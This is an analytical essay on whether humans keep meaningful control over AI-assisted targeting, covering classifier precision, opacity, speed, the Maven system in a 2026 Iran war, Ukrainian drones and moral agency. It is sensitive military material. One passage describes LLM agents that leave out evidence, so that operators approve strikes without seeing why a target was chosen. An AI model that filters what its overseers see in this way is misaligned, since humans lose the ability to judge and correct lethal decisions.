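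A person's status can also change after the weapon is launched. Laurent Gisel, head of the ICRC's weapons unit, made this point in an AFP interview reproduced in HeadTopics' *Red Cross calls for binding rules on autonomous weapons*. A combatant may surrender or be wounded between activation and firing, and the law then protects him. Peter Maurer, a former president of the ICRC, imagined a different problem in *We must decide what role we want human beings to play*. A weapon's sensor reacts to civilian buses because they are shaped like troop transports, and the weapon strikes every bus over a wide area. The weapon has not malfunctioned, but its target profile is too coarse to tell the buses from troop transports.

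Gaps in the data can also be uneven. Bruun and Bo (2025), in *'Constant care' must be taken to address bias in military AI*, argue that bias in these systems takes more complex and subtle forms than policy debates suggest, and that it may affect compliance with the rule of precautions in particular. For example, if an intelligence service has tapped far more phones in one district than in the next, men from the first district will have more recorded contacts with suspects, and higher risk scores, even if they behave the same way as men in the next. An operator who sees only the score can't tell whether a man's score is high because he is dangerous or because more phones were tapped in his district.

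Soldiers also have to judge by shapes and often misjudge them, and software may draw on far more information than any soldier has. Wood and colleagues describe MetaConstellation, a platform by the American company Palantir that combines satellite images, radar, acoustic detectors, ships' identification signals and social media posts. More data helps if it contains evidence of the missing fact. A camera that is close enough can capture raised hands, and developers can train software to recognise them. But there may be no evidence of why a man is carrying a rifle. A soldier on the spot can shout at him and see what he does, whereas an operator can do something similar only if she has a patrol nearby and time to call it.

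### When targets are rare

A classifier can become much less trustworthy when its targets are rare, even if its error rates are the same as in trials. Suppose it flags 95 per cent of military lorries and wrongly flags 2 per cent of civilian ones. In a trial with 5,000 lorries of each kind, it flags 4,750 military lorries and 100 civilian ones. Its precision, the share of flagged lorries that are military, is therefore about 98 per cent.

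Now an army uses the same software on a main road where only 100 of every 10,000 lorries are military. It flags 95 of these and 198 civilian lorries. Precision has fallen to 32 per cent, and two out of three flagged lorries are civilian. If only 10 in 10,000 are military, precision is below 5 per cent. In general,

precision = *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)),

where *s* is the share of targets that the software flags, *f* is the share of other objects that it wrongly flags, and *p* is the share of targets among everything it sees. The first two numbers describe the software, and trials can measure them. The third describes the road, and somebody has to find it out on the spot.

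An operator who remembers "98 per cent" from her training will therefore trust the software far too much on this road. She can correct the mistake without understanding neural networks, but she needs to know roughly how much of the traffic is military, and the targeting screen may not show this.

A second source of evidence can make the identification much more reliable. Before the classifier flags a lorry on the main road, the odds that it is military are 1 to 99. A flag multiplies those odds by *s*/*f*, or 47.5, to roughly 1 to 2. If a second sensor is equally accurate and makes its errors independently, its flag multiplies the odds by 47.5 again, and the chance that the lorry is military rises to about 96 per cent. But if both sensors respond to the same thing, such as the outline of a tarpaulin, the second flag adds almost no information. An operator who sees two flags therefore has to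 know whether they come from separate evidence.

Searching for a person in a large database has the same difficulty on a larger scale. Wood and colleagues report that Clearview AI, which sells facial recognition software, has offered its services to Ukraine. The company claims to hold 10 billion images of faces, 2 billion of them from Russian social media, but the reliability of its system remains unclear. If the software wrongly matched two different people only once in 10 million comparisons, a search through 10 billion images would still return about a thousand false matches, even if the person was not in the database. If the screen shows only the closest match, the operator sees one convincing face and does not learn how many others also matched.

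### Reviewing a list of people

Lavender, the Israeli database that ranks people as possible targets, is limited by both missing facts and the rarity of targets. Phone records and changes of address are at best signs that somebody belongs to an armed group, and members are a minority of almost any population an army might screen. Precision also falls when a commander lowers the threshold for treating someone as a target, because the evidence against the added people is weaker.

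Someone who reviews such a list can check whether the man in the house is the man on the list, perhaps by comparing a photograph or a recording of his voice. She can also check whether the man on the list is a fighter, and only this second check tests the software's assessment. If she checks only identity, she could get every identity right and still approve every civilian whom the software had misclassified as a fighter.

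Accounts differ on how long the Israeli reviewers spent on each name. That time limits what a reviewer can find out. For a hypothetical list of 10,000 names, a single reviewer would need about 56 hours at 20 seconds a name and about 1,670 hours at ten minutes a name. Twenty reviewers working ten hours a day would finish the quick review in under three hours and the thorough one in just over eight days. An army that compiles its list over several months could spend eight days reviewing it, so the software does not force it to choose the quick review.

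Ten minutes would help little, however, if the reviewer had only the phone records the software used to calculate the score. She would probably see the same suspicious pattern and reach the same conclusion. To recognize the fighter's brother, she needs a different kind of evidence, such as a report from somebody who knows the family.

### Answers without reasons

In *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law* (Hua, 2020), the lawyer Shin-Shin Hua distinguishes two complaints that critics often treat as one. A system is unpredictable if people can't tell beforehand how it will process a new input, and inscrutable if they can't explain afterwards why it made a decision. Either problem can occur without the other. A shepherd can predict his dog very well without knowing what happens in its brain, and an engineer may understand every part of a pinball machine but be unable to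 predict where the ball will go.

Deep learning, the method behind most image recognition, is useful because a network finds for itself which features of an image matter, but this also tends to make it inscrutable. In older methods, people specified those features. Hua notes that a deep network can draw distinctions that its trainers could not have written down as rules. Project Ploughshares' *Agentic warfare and the role of the human* asks whether control is meaningful if an operator approves a network's targeting decision but cannot understand the network's reasoning.

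Schwarz's main example is a network that distinguished wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. But somebody discovered that it relied on the snow, so the example supports only the claim that such a fault is easy to miss until somebody looks for it. Schwarz's wider argument about opacity depends on a stronger claim. The example also doesn't show how common these faults are in military software.

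Developers can look for this fault without understanding the network's internal values. They can put the same tank on snow, sand and grass and compare the scores. If the score falls sharply on grass, the network relies too much on the background. Such tests can only find faults that somebody has thought of, and a network may rely on a feature that no one would suspect, such as a mark left by one camera.

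Engineers also try to show operators how the software reached its answer. One common method colours the parts of an image that contributed most to the score. If the snow is coloured, the operator has a good reason to reject the answer. If the gun turret is coloured, she learns that the software responded to the vehicle rather than its background, but an inflatable decoy also has a turret. An explanation can look sensible and accurately describe how the software reached its answer even when that answer is wrong.

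This may be one reason why explanations can increase misplaced trust, as Romeo and Conti found. A coloured turret gives a hurried operator one more reason to agree with the recommendation. To find out whether an explanation helps, an armed force would have to count how many right and wrong recommendations its operators reject with and without it.

Explanations probably help more during development than during use. A developer who has a month and ten thousand images can notice that the explanations keep highlighting the snow, and retrain the network. An operator would struggle to discover this from one image in ten seconds.

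### When conditions change

A classifier learns patterns from images its developers collected, but a war soon produces scenes unlike those images. It snows, smoke covers the road, or the enemy starts to hide its lorries under farm tarpaulins. Suppose that at dusk the software wrongly flags 6 per cent of civilian lorries instead of 2 per cent. On the main road, with 100 military lorries in 10,000, precision then falls from 32 per cent to about 14 per cent. The operator may see no change on the screen, and the scores may stay high.

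In 2021 the ICRC observed that armed forces mostly used autonomous weapons against certain military objects, for short periods, in places without civilians, and under close supervision. It also noted military interest in using them against a wider range of targets, over larger areas, for longer periods, and in cities. Each of these changes makes the weapon more likely to encounter conditions its developers never tested. The ICRC added that machine learning would make it even harder for users to anticipate and limit a weapon's effects.

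Some systems also change themselves through reinforcement learning, in which they try out actions and adjust according to the results. Hua points out that they can do this while in use, whereas conventional neural networks are trained first and used afterwards. Such a weapon could adapt to smoke or new camouflage without waiting for its developers, but its commander would then be relying on trials of an earlier version. If the army stops the weapon from learning in the field, the trials stay valid for longer, but the enemy has more time to exploit its weaknesses.

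Repeating the trials would help with either choice. The ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog's *The impossibility of responsible military AI governance* (2024) treats ongoing checks as the minimum requirement for fielding military AI, and notes that they take time, which is scarce in war. It also calls for procedures that allow for not using a system at all if nobody has tested it properly. Not knowing how the software performs in her current setting would then be a reason for an operator to switch it off. Under fire, though, she may be more inclined to treat the last good test result as still valid.

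### When software frames the question

So far the operator has received an answer to a question that people chose, such as whether a lorry is military. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, Davidovic (2026) argues that a newer type of software, an agent built around a large language model (the technology behind chatbots), takes over much of the work of deciding what to ask and what counts as evidence. Given a goal in ordinary language, the agent plans steps, uses tools such as databases and sensors, assesses the results, and repeats this until it reaches the goal.

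Davidovic starts with Lattice, a system by the American arms company Anduril that merges data from thousands of sensors into a single picture of the battlefield. She stresses that there is no public evidence that Lattice is built around a language model, but uses it to illustrate what an agent might do. In older systems, developers had to specify in advance what should trigger an alert, such as an object crossing a perimeter. A commander could instead tell an agent that a hostage may be on one of several trucks and ask it to work out which. The agent might find that three cameras had picked up a little blue, the colour of the hostage's clothes, and identify the most likely truck.

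The agent has to make choices that analysts used to make, such as whether to send another drone for a closer look, whether its evidence is good enough, and whether to consult a person. It also interprets conflicting reports. If a drone's video shows four vehicles and an intercepted request for fuel implies a different number, a conventional system might average the figures or discard one, while an agent may treat the discrepancy as a clue. The agent also breaks an order such as "maintain air superiority over sector 7" into smaller tasks, and reorders them when a new aircraft appears on the radar.

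The agent's memory adds another difficulty. If the agent recorded last week that tree shade altered the colour of a certain vehicle, it may accept a weaker match today. Two situations that look the same to the operator can then produce different recommendations. Davidovic notes that an observer may be unable to tell whether the agent had information the observer lacked or made a mistake.

The operator can still reject the agent's recommendation, but the best reason to do so may be in a recording from a fourth camera, which the agent classified as unreliable and left out. Davidovic compares the operator to a prosecutor who hears from a police officer that the accused was near the scene and owned the right kind of gun, but not that a video proves his alibi. The prosecutor signs the charge, but anyone trying to explain why an innocent man was charged would look first at what the officer chose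 to pass on.

Davidovic therefore sets a minimum standard that human judgement must help explain why a particular target was struck. It is not enough that the strike required a human click. She concludes that agents that combine data or manage a battle in lethal operations fail this standard, and so can't meet the demand for "context-appropriate human judgment and control" in the December 2025 draft by the UN's expert group.

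Commanders have always relied on other people's selections. A staff officer who condenses a hundred reports into one page decides what his general will think about. But he is a person, and his judgement is part of the explanation of the strike. The general, and later a court, can ask him what he left out. If an AI agent writes the page, the general's position may look the same to her, but the step before hers no longer involves human judgement.

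The prosecutor's case also suggests a remedy, since she could demand the whole file. Davidovic replies that there is far too much data for people to oversee an agent in real time, so they would need another AI tool, which would also have to interpret the data. This is a strong objection to checking everything, but a weaker one to checking a sample. Analysts could compare 50 recommendations a week with the original recordings and count how often the agent had left out something important. The army could use that count to decide whether to keep using the agent, but an operator couldn't tell from it whether the recommendation in front of her omits something important.

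Nobody outside the armed forces knows how far this has gone. Davidovic quotes a January 2026 strategy in which the United States promises AI agents "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", and reports that a Pentagon unit then offered 100 million dollars in prizes for software for directing autonomous vehicles in plain language. Her claim is limited to certain uses. She accepts that human control can reduce the risks of simpler software, such as the object recognition in a drone that flies into its target. She considers a ban on battlefield agents unrealistic, and recommends better testing, safeguards that don't depend on a language model's interpretation, and a limit on how far removed human judgement may be from the outcome.

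### The Red Cross warning

In November 2026, a few days after the CCW's members failed to agree to negotiate a treaty, the ICRC's president told the Security Council that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities "beyond the limits of human control" (Spoljaric, 2026, *ICRC president*). According to El Balad's Arabic summary of the speech, *الصليب الأحمر يحذر*, she warned governments not to wait until military AI had become so widespread, entrenched or powerful that nobody could oversee it effectively.

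The News International's headline, *AI weapons could soon be impossible to control, Red Cross warns*, goes further than the ICRC official it quotes, Cordula Droege, who said only that without regulation it will be "much more difficult to put the genie back in the bottle". She was talking about whether governments can still restrain the technology, not whether operators can control their own weapons. The ICRC had addressed operators in an earlier statement to the Security Council, *UN Security Council*, which argued that AI increases the risk that users will be unable to "understand, predict, and control" an autonomous weapon's functioning and effects.

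### Knowing what a weapon will do

A person can predict what something will do without understanding how it works, as the shepherd does, and many lawyers and officers think that prediction is enough. A fighter pilot needs to know her heat-seeking missile's range, how often it misses, and how it responds to a flare, but not how its sensor works. On this view, a commander needs a functional understanding of an AI-supported weapon, which means reliable knowledge of what it will do in given conditions, and can leave its inner workings to the engineers.

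Hua defends a legal version of this that Alan Schuller proposed. Schuller requires no further human control while a weapon operates if it is reasonably predictable that the weapon will comply with the law of war. Hua thinks a general rule requiring human approval before each attack could lead to more civilian deaths if future weapons follow the law better without it. She also sets a higher standard than Schuller. She argues that developers should make compliance as predictable as they can, since they can program many learning systems to pursue a goal as effectively as possible.

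This is a good answer to the complaint about opacity. If a weapon has behaved well in thousands of varied trials, its users have a reason to rely on it even if they can't read its internal values. Most soldiers have never had a better reason to rely on their equipment. Schwarz's wolf example does not refute this, because trials with wolves on grass would have exposed the network's flaw.

The trials have to be extensive, though. If a weapon makes no wrongful attack in 100 independent trials, its true rate of wrongful attacks could still be as high as about 3 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a thousand, testers need about 3,000 trials without a wrongful attack. These results hold only for conditions like those of the trials. If smoke, snow, dusk and city streets each affect the software differently, testers need about 3,000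 trials for each. They can run that many in simulation, but then they have to show that the simulated conditions resemble the real ones.

Functional understanding is also harder for the commander than it sounds. In the main road example, she would have to know that the software flags too many civilian lorries at dusk and that only one lorry in a hundred is military, and she would have to notice that it is getting dark. The ship's captain who switches on her gun in a clear stretch of sea can manage the equivalent because she faces few kinds of object and can see most of what matters. An officer who sends a weapon into a town for six hours may have read an equally good test report and still be unable to tell whether it applies.

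Missing facts are a harder problem for this approach. To measure how often a weapon complies with the law, testers need to know the right answer in every trial. They know which of their vehicles are tanks, but they may not agree on whether a given number of civilian deaths would be excessive, which leaves them no standard for scoring the weapon's judgements of proportionality. Hua's idea of a weapon that minimises civilian harm has a similar weakness, since the weapon would need a good estimate of how many people are behind a wall. Spoljaric (2024), in *Statement by ICRC President Mirjana Spoljaric*, asked how a user can rule out excessive harm without knowing exactly what, where or when the weapon will strike.

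One possible reply is that a commander doesn't have to know exactly which strike the weapon will make if she limits it to an area and a period in which every strike it could make would be acceptable. The ICRC itself has proposed limits on targets, duration and area as practical elements of human control in its position paper *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict*. These limits make up for missing knowledge by reducing the number of things that can go wrong. They work at sea and in an empty desert, but in a town, limits strict enough to make every possible strike acceptable might leave the weapon with almost nothing it could attack.

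According to El Balad's summary, Spoljaric also said in November 2026 that each attack still requires human judgement even if a system can apply the law accurately. Such a system would have closed the legally relevant gaps in knowledge, so the case for keeping a person involved must rest on another reason, for example that killing calls for a moral decision.

Agents with memories are the worst case for the functional approach. A trial on Monday shows how the agent behaves with the memories it has stored so far, but by Friday a week of fighting may have changed which evidence it treats as sufficient. An army could make the trials informative again by restoring the agent's memory to a tested state before every mission. But this would remove much of the agent's appeal, because when it detected a radar pattern that had preceded an ambush on Wednesday, it would have no record of the ambush.

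## Whether there is time to intervene

An operator who knows enough about a weapon still needs time to use that knowledge. Schwarz calls speed "perhaps the most obvious challenge" to meaningful human control. She argues that the machine finishes its task before a person can respond. She also argues that software that predicts and recommends pushes people to act at once, even when they have time to think.

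The two claims need different evidence. Reaction time depends on distances and speeds, with or without AI. Urgency depends on how people and organisations behave, and Schwarz cites no study showing that recommendations create it. The remedies differ too. Making an operator wait 30 seconds before approving a strike might reduce false urgency, but the same delay on a ship under missile attack could allow the missiles to sink the ship.

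### A missile at 15 kilometres

Suppose that a missile comes into a ship's view at 15 kilometres and flies straight at it. At 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, it arrives in 50 seconds. At 900 metres per second it arrives in about 17. If the ship needs 20 seconds in total to detect the missile and to fire, the time left for a person's judgement is

*t* = *d*/*v* − 20 seconds,

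where *d* is the distance and *v* the missile's speed. The slower missile leaves 30 seconds. The faster one leaves none, and it would hit the ship about three seconds before even a fully automatic defence had fired. Against that missile, the navy has to speed up its equipment as well as remove the wait for approval. On these assumptions, nobody has time to judge any missile faster than 750 metres per second.

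Even 30 seconds overstates the time available, because the defence has to destroy the missile some distance from the ship, or the wreckage may hit it. If it must do so 1.5 kilometres away, the officer has 25 seconds to respond to the slower missile, or about six seconds for each if four arrive together. She might check whether an object is sending a friendly aircraft's identification signal, but could do little else.

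The curve of the Earth hides a missile flying just above the waves until it is close. A radar 20 metres above the water can first see a missile at a height of five metres from about 28 kilometres away, which leaves the crew 11 seconds against the faster missile. A radar on an aircraft at 3,000 metres could in principle see it from more than 200 kilometres away and give the crew about four minutes. How much time the crew has therefore depends partly on what equipment the navy has bought and where it sends its ships.

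Navies have dealt with this problem since the late 1970s by leaving human approval out of the firing sequence. GulfLINK's *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System*, a US defence department page, lists search, threat evaluation, firing and ceasing fire among the Phalanx gun's automatic functions. Kunstmann (2025), in *Close-in Weapons Systems*, an article for the US Navy, describes such weapons as "created for automated responses that exceed human reaction times". An officer switches the gun to automatic beforehand, and it then fires at whatever fits its criteria until somebody switches it off. SeaRAM gains a little time by combining the gun's sensors with a longer-range missile launcher, but Defense Industry Daily's *Phalanx CIWS* notes that supersonic missiles reduce that gain.

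So Schwarz is right about the individual shot, and this has been true for as long as these guns have existed. But even Phalanx does not always have to react this fast. A later version also fires at small boats and helicopters, and the navy keeps a person in the loop for those targets. A speedboat travelling at 20 metres per second takes more than four minutes to cover five kilometres.

### Thirteen thousand targets

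The war that the United States and Israel launched against Iran on 28 February 2026 is a better test of the claim about urgency, because much of what American forces attacked was stationary. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said American forces used the Maven Smart System to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. That is about 340 a day, or one every four minutes. On the first day they struck more than 1,000, or at least one every 86 seconds. *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026), by the civilian-harm monitor Airwars, compared published figures and found more targets struck per day in the opening days than in any other recent American or Israeli campaign.

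Official descriptions of how much time the software saved don't agree. Stanley (2026) told Congress in *Written Statement for the Record* that the software had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds", but wrote a page later that the time needed to synchronise targeting in the region had fallen from weeks to hours. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, spoke of hours and sometimes days becoming seconds. He also promised humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. He did not identify the systems, according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*.

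Palantir, which makes Maven, has a commercial reason to advertise speed. Its chief executive, Alex Karp, said that a system that reduces the time between detection and attack from hours to seconds makes an adversary obsolete. But Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) reports that Palantir and the Pentagon declined to comment on how Maven had performed in Iran.

None of these statements specifies which step takes seconds. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, describes the steps. Software draws a yellow box around a possible target in a video. A user selects the target, compares the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, and orders the attack in the same program. Drew Cukor, the founding director of Project Maven, said that before such software, people spent 97 per cent of their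 time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. The software leaves people more time to think if the seconds refer to collecting data, but almost none if they refer to approving an attack.

Faster information can give people more time. Patricia Brennan, a US Air Force officer, writes in The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* that the head of Air Force Special Operations Command credited AI with cutting the delay before intelligence reached the cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. A pilot who learns of a missile battery that much earlier has longer to decide how to respond.

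The number of strikes per day does not measure how long anyone looked at each target either. If 50 teams had worked in parallel through the first day, each could have spent more than an hour on every target it handled. Analysts could also have done much of the checking years before. CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* says that the first day's targets came from a long-standing list. After ten days the pace settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, partly because aircraft needed maintenance and crews needed rest. CSIS thinks the original list was probably also running out, and people need time to identify and validate new targets.

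Press reports add some details, mostly from unnamed sources. The Washington Post, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*, reported that Maven, working with the language model Claude, suggested hundreds of targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also relies on media reports for its account of how Maven contributed to the tempo of operations. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein, a former American official, says that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review targets, but he gives no figure. Outsiders do not know how many of the 13,000 targets the software found first or, as with Lavender, how long a person spent on a typical target.

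### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) draws on accounts from officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon investigation. The school stood on land that had been part of a military compound, and the main intelligence database still listed it as a military site. Satellite pictures showed that the school was walled off from the base and had separate entrances by 2017, and that it had a painted playground by 2018. An analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the targeting database.

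The officials said that the administration's demand for an overwhelming first assault left less time to finalise targets. Staff had taken hours to prepare target lists in earlier wars, but with Maven they did much of that work in several minutes. Some staff relied too much on the software and expected it to flag outdated information, though it is not clear why. Palantir replies that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that no evidence shows its software was at fault. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* points out that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system decided on its own to attack the school.

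On this account people hurried because of a political order, whereas Schwarz argues that the software itself creates the urgency. The software may still have contributed indirectly. CSIS estimates that 1,000 targets in a day was ten times what American forces could have managed before Maven, so the order might not have seemed feasible without it. A commander who knows that her staff can prepare a list in minutes also has less reason to give them a day. Such an indirect effect fits Schwarz's broader idea that technology shapes its users' aims better than her specific claim that recommendations feel urgent. People also make fatal mistakes in a hurry without AI, as the crew of the Vincennes did in 1988.

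More time might not have saved the school. The site had been mislabeled in the database for years, and nobody had corrected the entry. An extra week would have helped only if somebody had used it to compare the entry with a recent picture. The Pentagon had cut Central Command's civilian harm prevention team from ten people to one, and no specialist in civilian harm reviewed the site. Officials were unsure whether a review would have raised questions.

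Software might do some of this checking. A person familiar with the matter said that Palantir has since added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, and that it has already caught some anomalies. Software that helps an army quickly assemble 1,000 targets could also help it quickly find the ten whose files are out of date, if the army asks for this check and waits for the result.

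### Drones that finish the attack

In Ukraine, operators often lose their connection to a drone before they run out of time to intervene. Russian jamming cuts the link, and a steep dive can break a satellite connection. In an interview relayed by HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*, Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator and now an analyst for a Ukrainian drone regiment, said that many drones have a "target lock". The operator finds and marks a target in the video, and the software keeps the drone on course for the last seconds of flight even if the link fails. Valle (2026), in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, similarly describes drones that people fly by hand until neural networks steer the last stretch.

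If the link fails 300 metres from the target and the drone flies at 30 metres per second, the operator cannot intervene in the last ten seconds before impact. She loses regulative control for that time, as a pilot does after firing a heat-seeking missile. But she chose the target herself and last saw it only seconds earlier.

Other arrangements leave much more to the software. An expert interviewed in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* described a drone that an operator guides towards an area and that then finds and identifies its target without her. He warned that an error on an independent flight of 200 kilometres could make the drone a danger to friendly forces or civilians. At 150 kilometres an hour, that flight takes 80 minutes, during which everything around the target may change. People may still say that this drone "finishes the attack" after losing contact, just as they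 may of one that flies on for ten seconds towards a lorry that somebody picked out.

How often Ukrainian forces use each arrangement is unclear. Zhluktenko said that people still play a significant part in all systems now in the field, especially in choosing the target. UNN quotes an expert who says AI selects and recognises targets in practically every long-range strike on Russian supplies that Ukrainian drone units show. Videos of these strikes don't show whether a person marked the target or the drone found it. Ukraine's defence ministry says that the LITAVR drone identifies its target and steers itself to the strike, and the company The Fourth Law sells a guidance module that can be added to several types of drone. Both have reasons to present their technology as capable.

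### Pressure from the other side

Armed forces also make decisions faster because they expect the enemy to do the same. Cooper said that AI tools let American leaders decide "faster than the enemy can react", and Stanley told Congress that American military pre-eminence depends on "decision advantage".

Suppose two armies hunt each other's missile launchers. A launcher's crew needs eight minutes to fire and drive away, but an officer takes ten minutes to approve a strike on it, so the strike usually comes too late. One army buys software that cuts approval to five minutes. The enemy's crews learn to leave in four. The army then stops checking targets through a second camera, which cuts approval to three minutes, and the enemy cuts its own approval time to match. The crews practise again and get away in just under three minutes. Launchers now escape about as often as they did at the start,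 but officers on both sides have seven fewer minutes to deliberate.

Neither army can easily go back alone, because the one that restored the ten-minute approval would hit fewer launchers while losing just as many of its own. Neither can see how long the other's officers deliberate, so a rumour that they have stopped may be enough to start another round of shortening approval times. Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it* reports American assurances that people will keep the final decision, and an assertion that China and Russia have no qualms about replacing them. If American planners believe that assertion, it will affect their decisions even if it is false.

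This argument assumes that being faster brings a real advantage. The war with Iran gives some reason to doubt that. According to O'Connor, Cooper had reportedly told the White House by July that the target list was mostly exhausted, yet in late November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region. Feldstein thinks that leaders "conflated speed/scale with military victory". One war cannot show that speed is useless, and the ability to strike quickly may have protected American crews. But if saving the last few minutes brings little advantage, a government can give up that extra speed without waiting for its rivals to agree.

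How much speed matters also depends on the task. For the ship's gun, it is essential. Against a launcher that is about to move, speed brings a large advantage, but an army has to weigh that against the risk of hitting the wrong vehicle. An army can nearly always wait another day to attack a building that has stood in the same place for ten years. The planners of the first strikes on Iran wanted to paralyse its forces before they could respond, which was a reason to hit many buildings at once. It was not a reason to hurry the preparations, because the side that starts a war can usually choose the date.

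### Limits before launch

People who think fast weapons can remain under control have a good reply to Schwarz: an officer can judge the possible shots before launch by limiting the types of target, duration, area and number of engagements. Besides such limits, the December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS would confine autonomous weapons to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

For this to work, what the officer knew at activation must still be true when the weapon fires. Suppose relevant changes, such as an ambulance arriving or a crew surrendering, happen at random, on average once every *m* minutes. The chance that nothing relevant has changed *t* minutes after her last check is *e*^(−*t*/*m*). In an empty stretch of sea with an average of one change every ten hours, the chance is still 97 per cent after 20 minutes. In a town with an average of one change every 40 minutes, it is 98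 per cent after one minute, 78 per cent after ten, and about 1 per cent after three hours. The rates are invented, but they show why a time limit that is strict in one place can be almost meaningless in another.

In the defence at sea, a captain switches her gun on for 20 minutes and sets it to fire only at fast, low-flying objects that head for the ship and come within five kilometres. A limit on speed alone would not protect an airliner, which flies at about 250 metres per second, not much slower than the slower missile. But an airliner normally flies high, and her crew can watch it approach. If they see it at 100 kilometres, they have more than six minutes to switch the gun off before it comes within range. The captain cannot veto a shot at a missile, but she can respond to slower changes that would make a shot wrong, such as an airliner approaching. This method is less reliable where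 friendly aircraft fly near the weapon, as they did near the Patriot batteries in 2003.

Suppose a commander sends a drone to search four square kilometres of a town for military lorries. She allows it to search for three hours and attack once. The streets are quiet when she launches it. In three hours, a person on foot can cross the area several times, and a lorry can drive in from 100 kilometres away. A school might let its pupils out. Medics might load the wounded into a lorry that had been carrying soldiers, or the driver might park beside a clinic. The drone could then attack the lorry within the commander's limits, although she would have called off the attack if she had seen the street.

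Allowing only one attack reduces the damage but does not make that attack more likely to be right. If one attack in five would be wrong, a drone that attacks ten times makes two wrongful attacks on average and a drone that attacks once makes 0.2, but anyone near the lorry still faces a one-in-five chance that the attack is wrong. Shortening the search helps more, because after five minutes there is still an 88 per cent chance that nothing relevant has changed in the town. However, five minutes give the drone little time to find anything.

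The commander could instead require the drone to send back a picture and wait for approval. Jamming may prevent this, so the army has to decide what the drone does without a link. It could let the drone continue only if an operator has marked the target within the last 15 seconds, and otherwise make it turn away. That rule would allow target lock as Zhluktenko describes it and forbid the unsupervised search. It would also waste drones and let some lorries escape, so an army that is losing ground will be tempted to extend the limit from 15 seconds to 15 minutes.

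Setting such limits also takes time, and planners can be as rushed as operators. The missiles that struck the school in Minab could not choose a target. People had selected the site before launch, and by the standards of this reply the attack was about as limited in area and number as an attack can be. The planners were wrong about the building. Larry Lewis, who has advised the American government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI can speed up such errors if it only copies what armed forces already do. A commander with three minutes to set a drone's search area may therefore do no better than an operator with three minutes to approve its target.

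## Whether the operator still makes a moral decision

A commander can set strict limits before launch, and an operator can have plenty of time to approve the strike, without either asking whether the people in the lorry should die. For Schwarz, control over a lethal act is morally meaningful only if somebody exercises moral agency, which she describes as the capacity "not just to have, but to take moral responsibility". Adapting Fischer and Ravizza, she sets four requirements. The operator must see herself as a moral agent among people who hold values and expect things of her. She must know enough to act as one, including having a reasonable idea of the consequences. She must be free of duress and undue influence. The process by which she decides must also be her own.

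### What deference, opacity and speed damage

Opacity mainly limits what the operator knows. Schwarz imagines a commander whose orders to kill put people with darker skin at a disadvantage. The operator probably knows something about his training and prejudices, so she may be able to see what is wrong and challenge him. If software has the same bias, she may not notice that there is anything to challenge. The example is plausible, since Schwarz cites studies in which the AI of driverless vehicles was worse at detecting pedestrians with darker skin. But some operators know their commander only as a voice on the radio, and testers can measure how a program's errors vary with skin colour more easily than they can measure a commander's prejudices.

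Deference weakens the operator's ownership of the decision, since she approves the strike only because the software recommended it. It may also change how she sees herself. Schwarz cites a master's thesis by Ilse Verdiesen at Delft, which found that military personnel in particular tend to attribute a mind and agency to autonomous weapons. That finding is less worrying than it sounds, because officers attribute minds to their subordinates and still accept responsibility for what those subordinates do.

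Speed can remove an operator's regulative control (the power to bring about a different outcome) but leave her guidance control (the ability to act on her own reasons) intact. An operator who deliberates for ten minutes before firing a missile she can't recall still acts on her own reasons. But with only two seconds to decide, she may be unable to consider any reasons, and would then lose guidance control too.

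Miller (2025), a philosopher who writes on military ethics, describes a case in which a single attacker approaches with civilians close by, and only an autonomous weapon can respond fast enough. The operator could physically override the weapon but has no time to judge whether she should, so she can change the outcome but cannot do so for good reasons. Miller thinks using such a weapon might still be justified if the attacker would otherwise kill a very large number of civilians. The moral responsibility would then lie with the commanders who chose to deploy it.

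### What Fischer and Ravizza's theory supports

Fischer and Ravizza hold that guidance control is enough for responsibility, so their theory gives little support to Schwarz's argument about speed. Losing the power to stop a weapon does not by itself make an operator less responsible for approving the strike.

The theory is more useful as an objection to deference, though it still allows quite a lot of it. An operator who knowingly adopts a policy of following the software is like someone who decides by tossing a coin. She may have chosen badly, but she is still responsible for the result. An operator who believes she is judging each target, but agrees with whatever appears on the screen, supports Schwarz's argument better.

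It is doubtful that a recommendation counts as undue influence, a term philosophers usually apply to hypnosis, brainwashing or threats. A direct order puts far more pressure on a soldier than a label on a screen, and most people still hold soldiers responsible for obeying criminal orders. It seems more promising to ask whether the software gives the operator reasons or gets her agreement without them. Pointing out a gun turret she had missed gives her a reason. Putting the "accept" button under her finger and hiding "reject" in a menu makes her more likely to agree without telling her anything about the target.

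An armed force could test whether operators still make a moral decision by showing them 100 pairs of scenes. In each pair, one scene shows soldiers beside a lorry and the other shows schoolchildren in the same place, and the software recommends an attack in both. Suppose one operator approves 90 of the attacks on soldiers and 15 of those on children, while another approves 92 and 85. The second operator's decisions hardly depend on whether the targets are children, so she lacks guidance control when she uses this system, however confident she feels.

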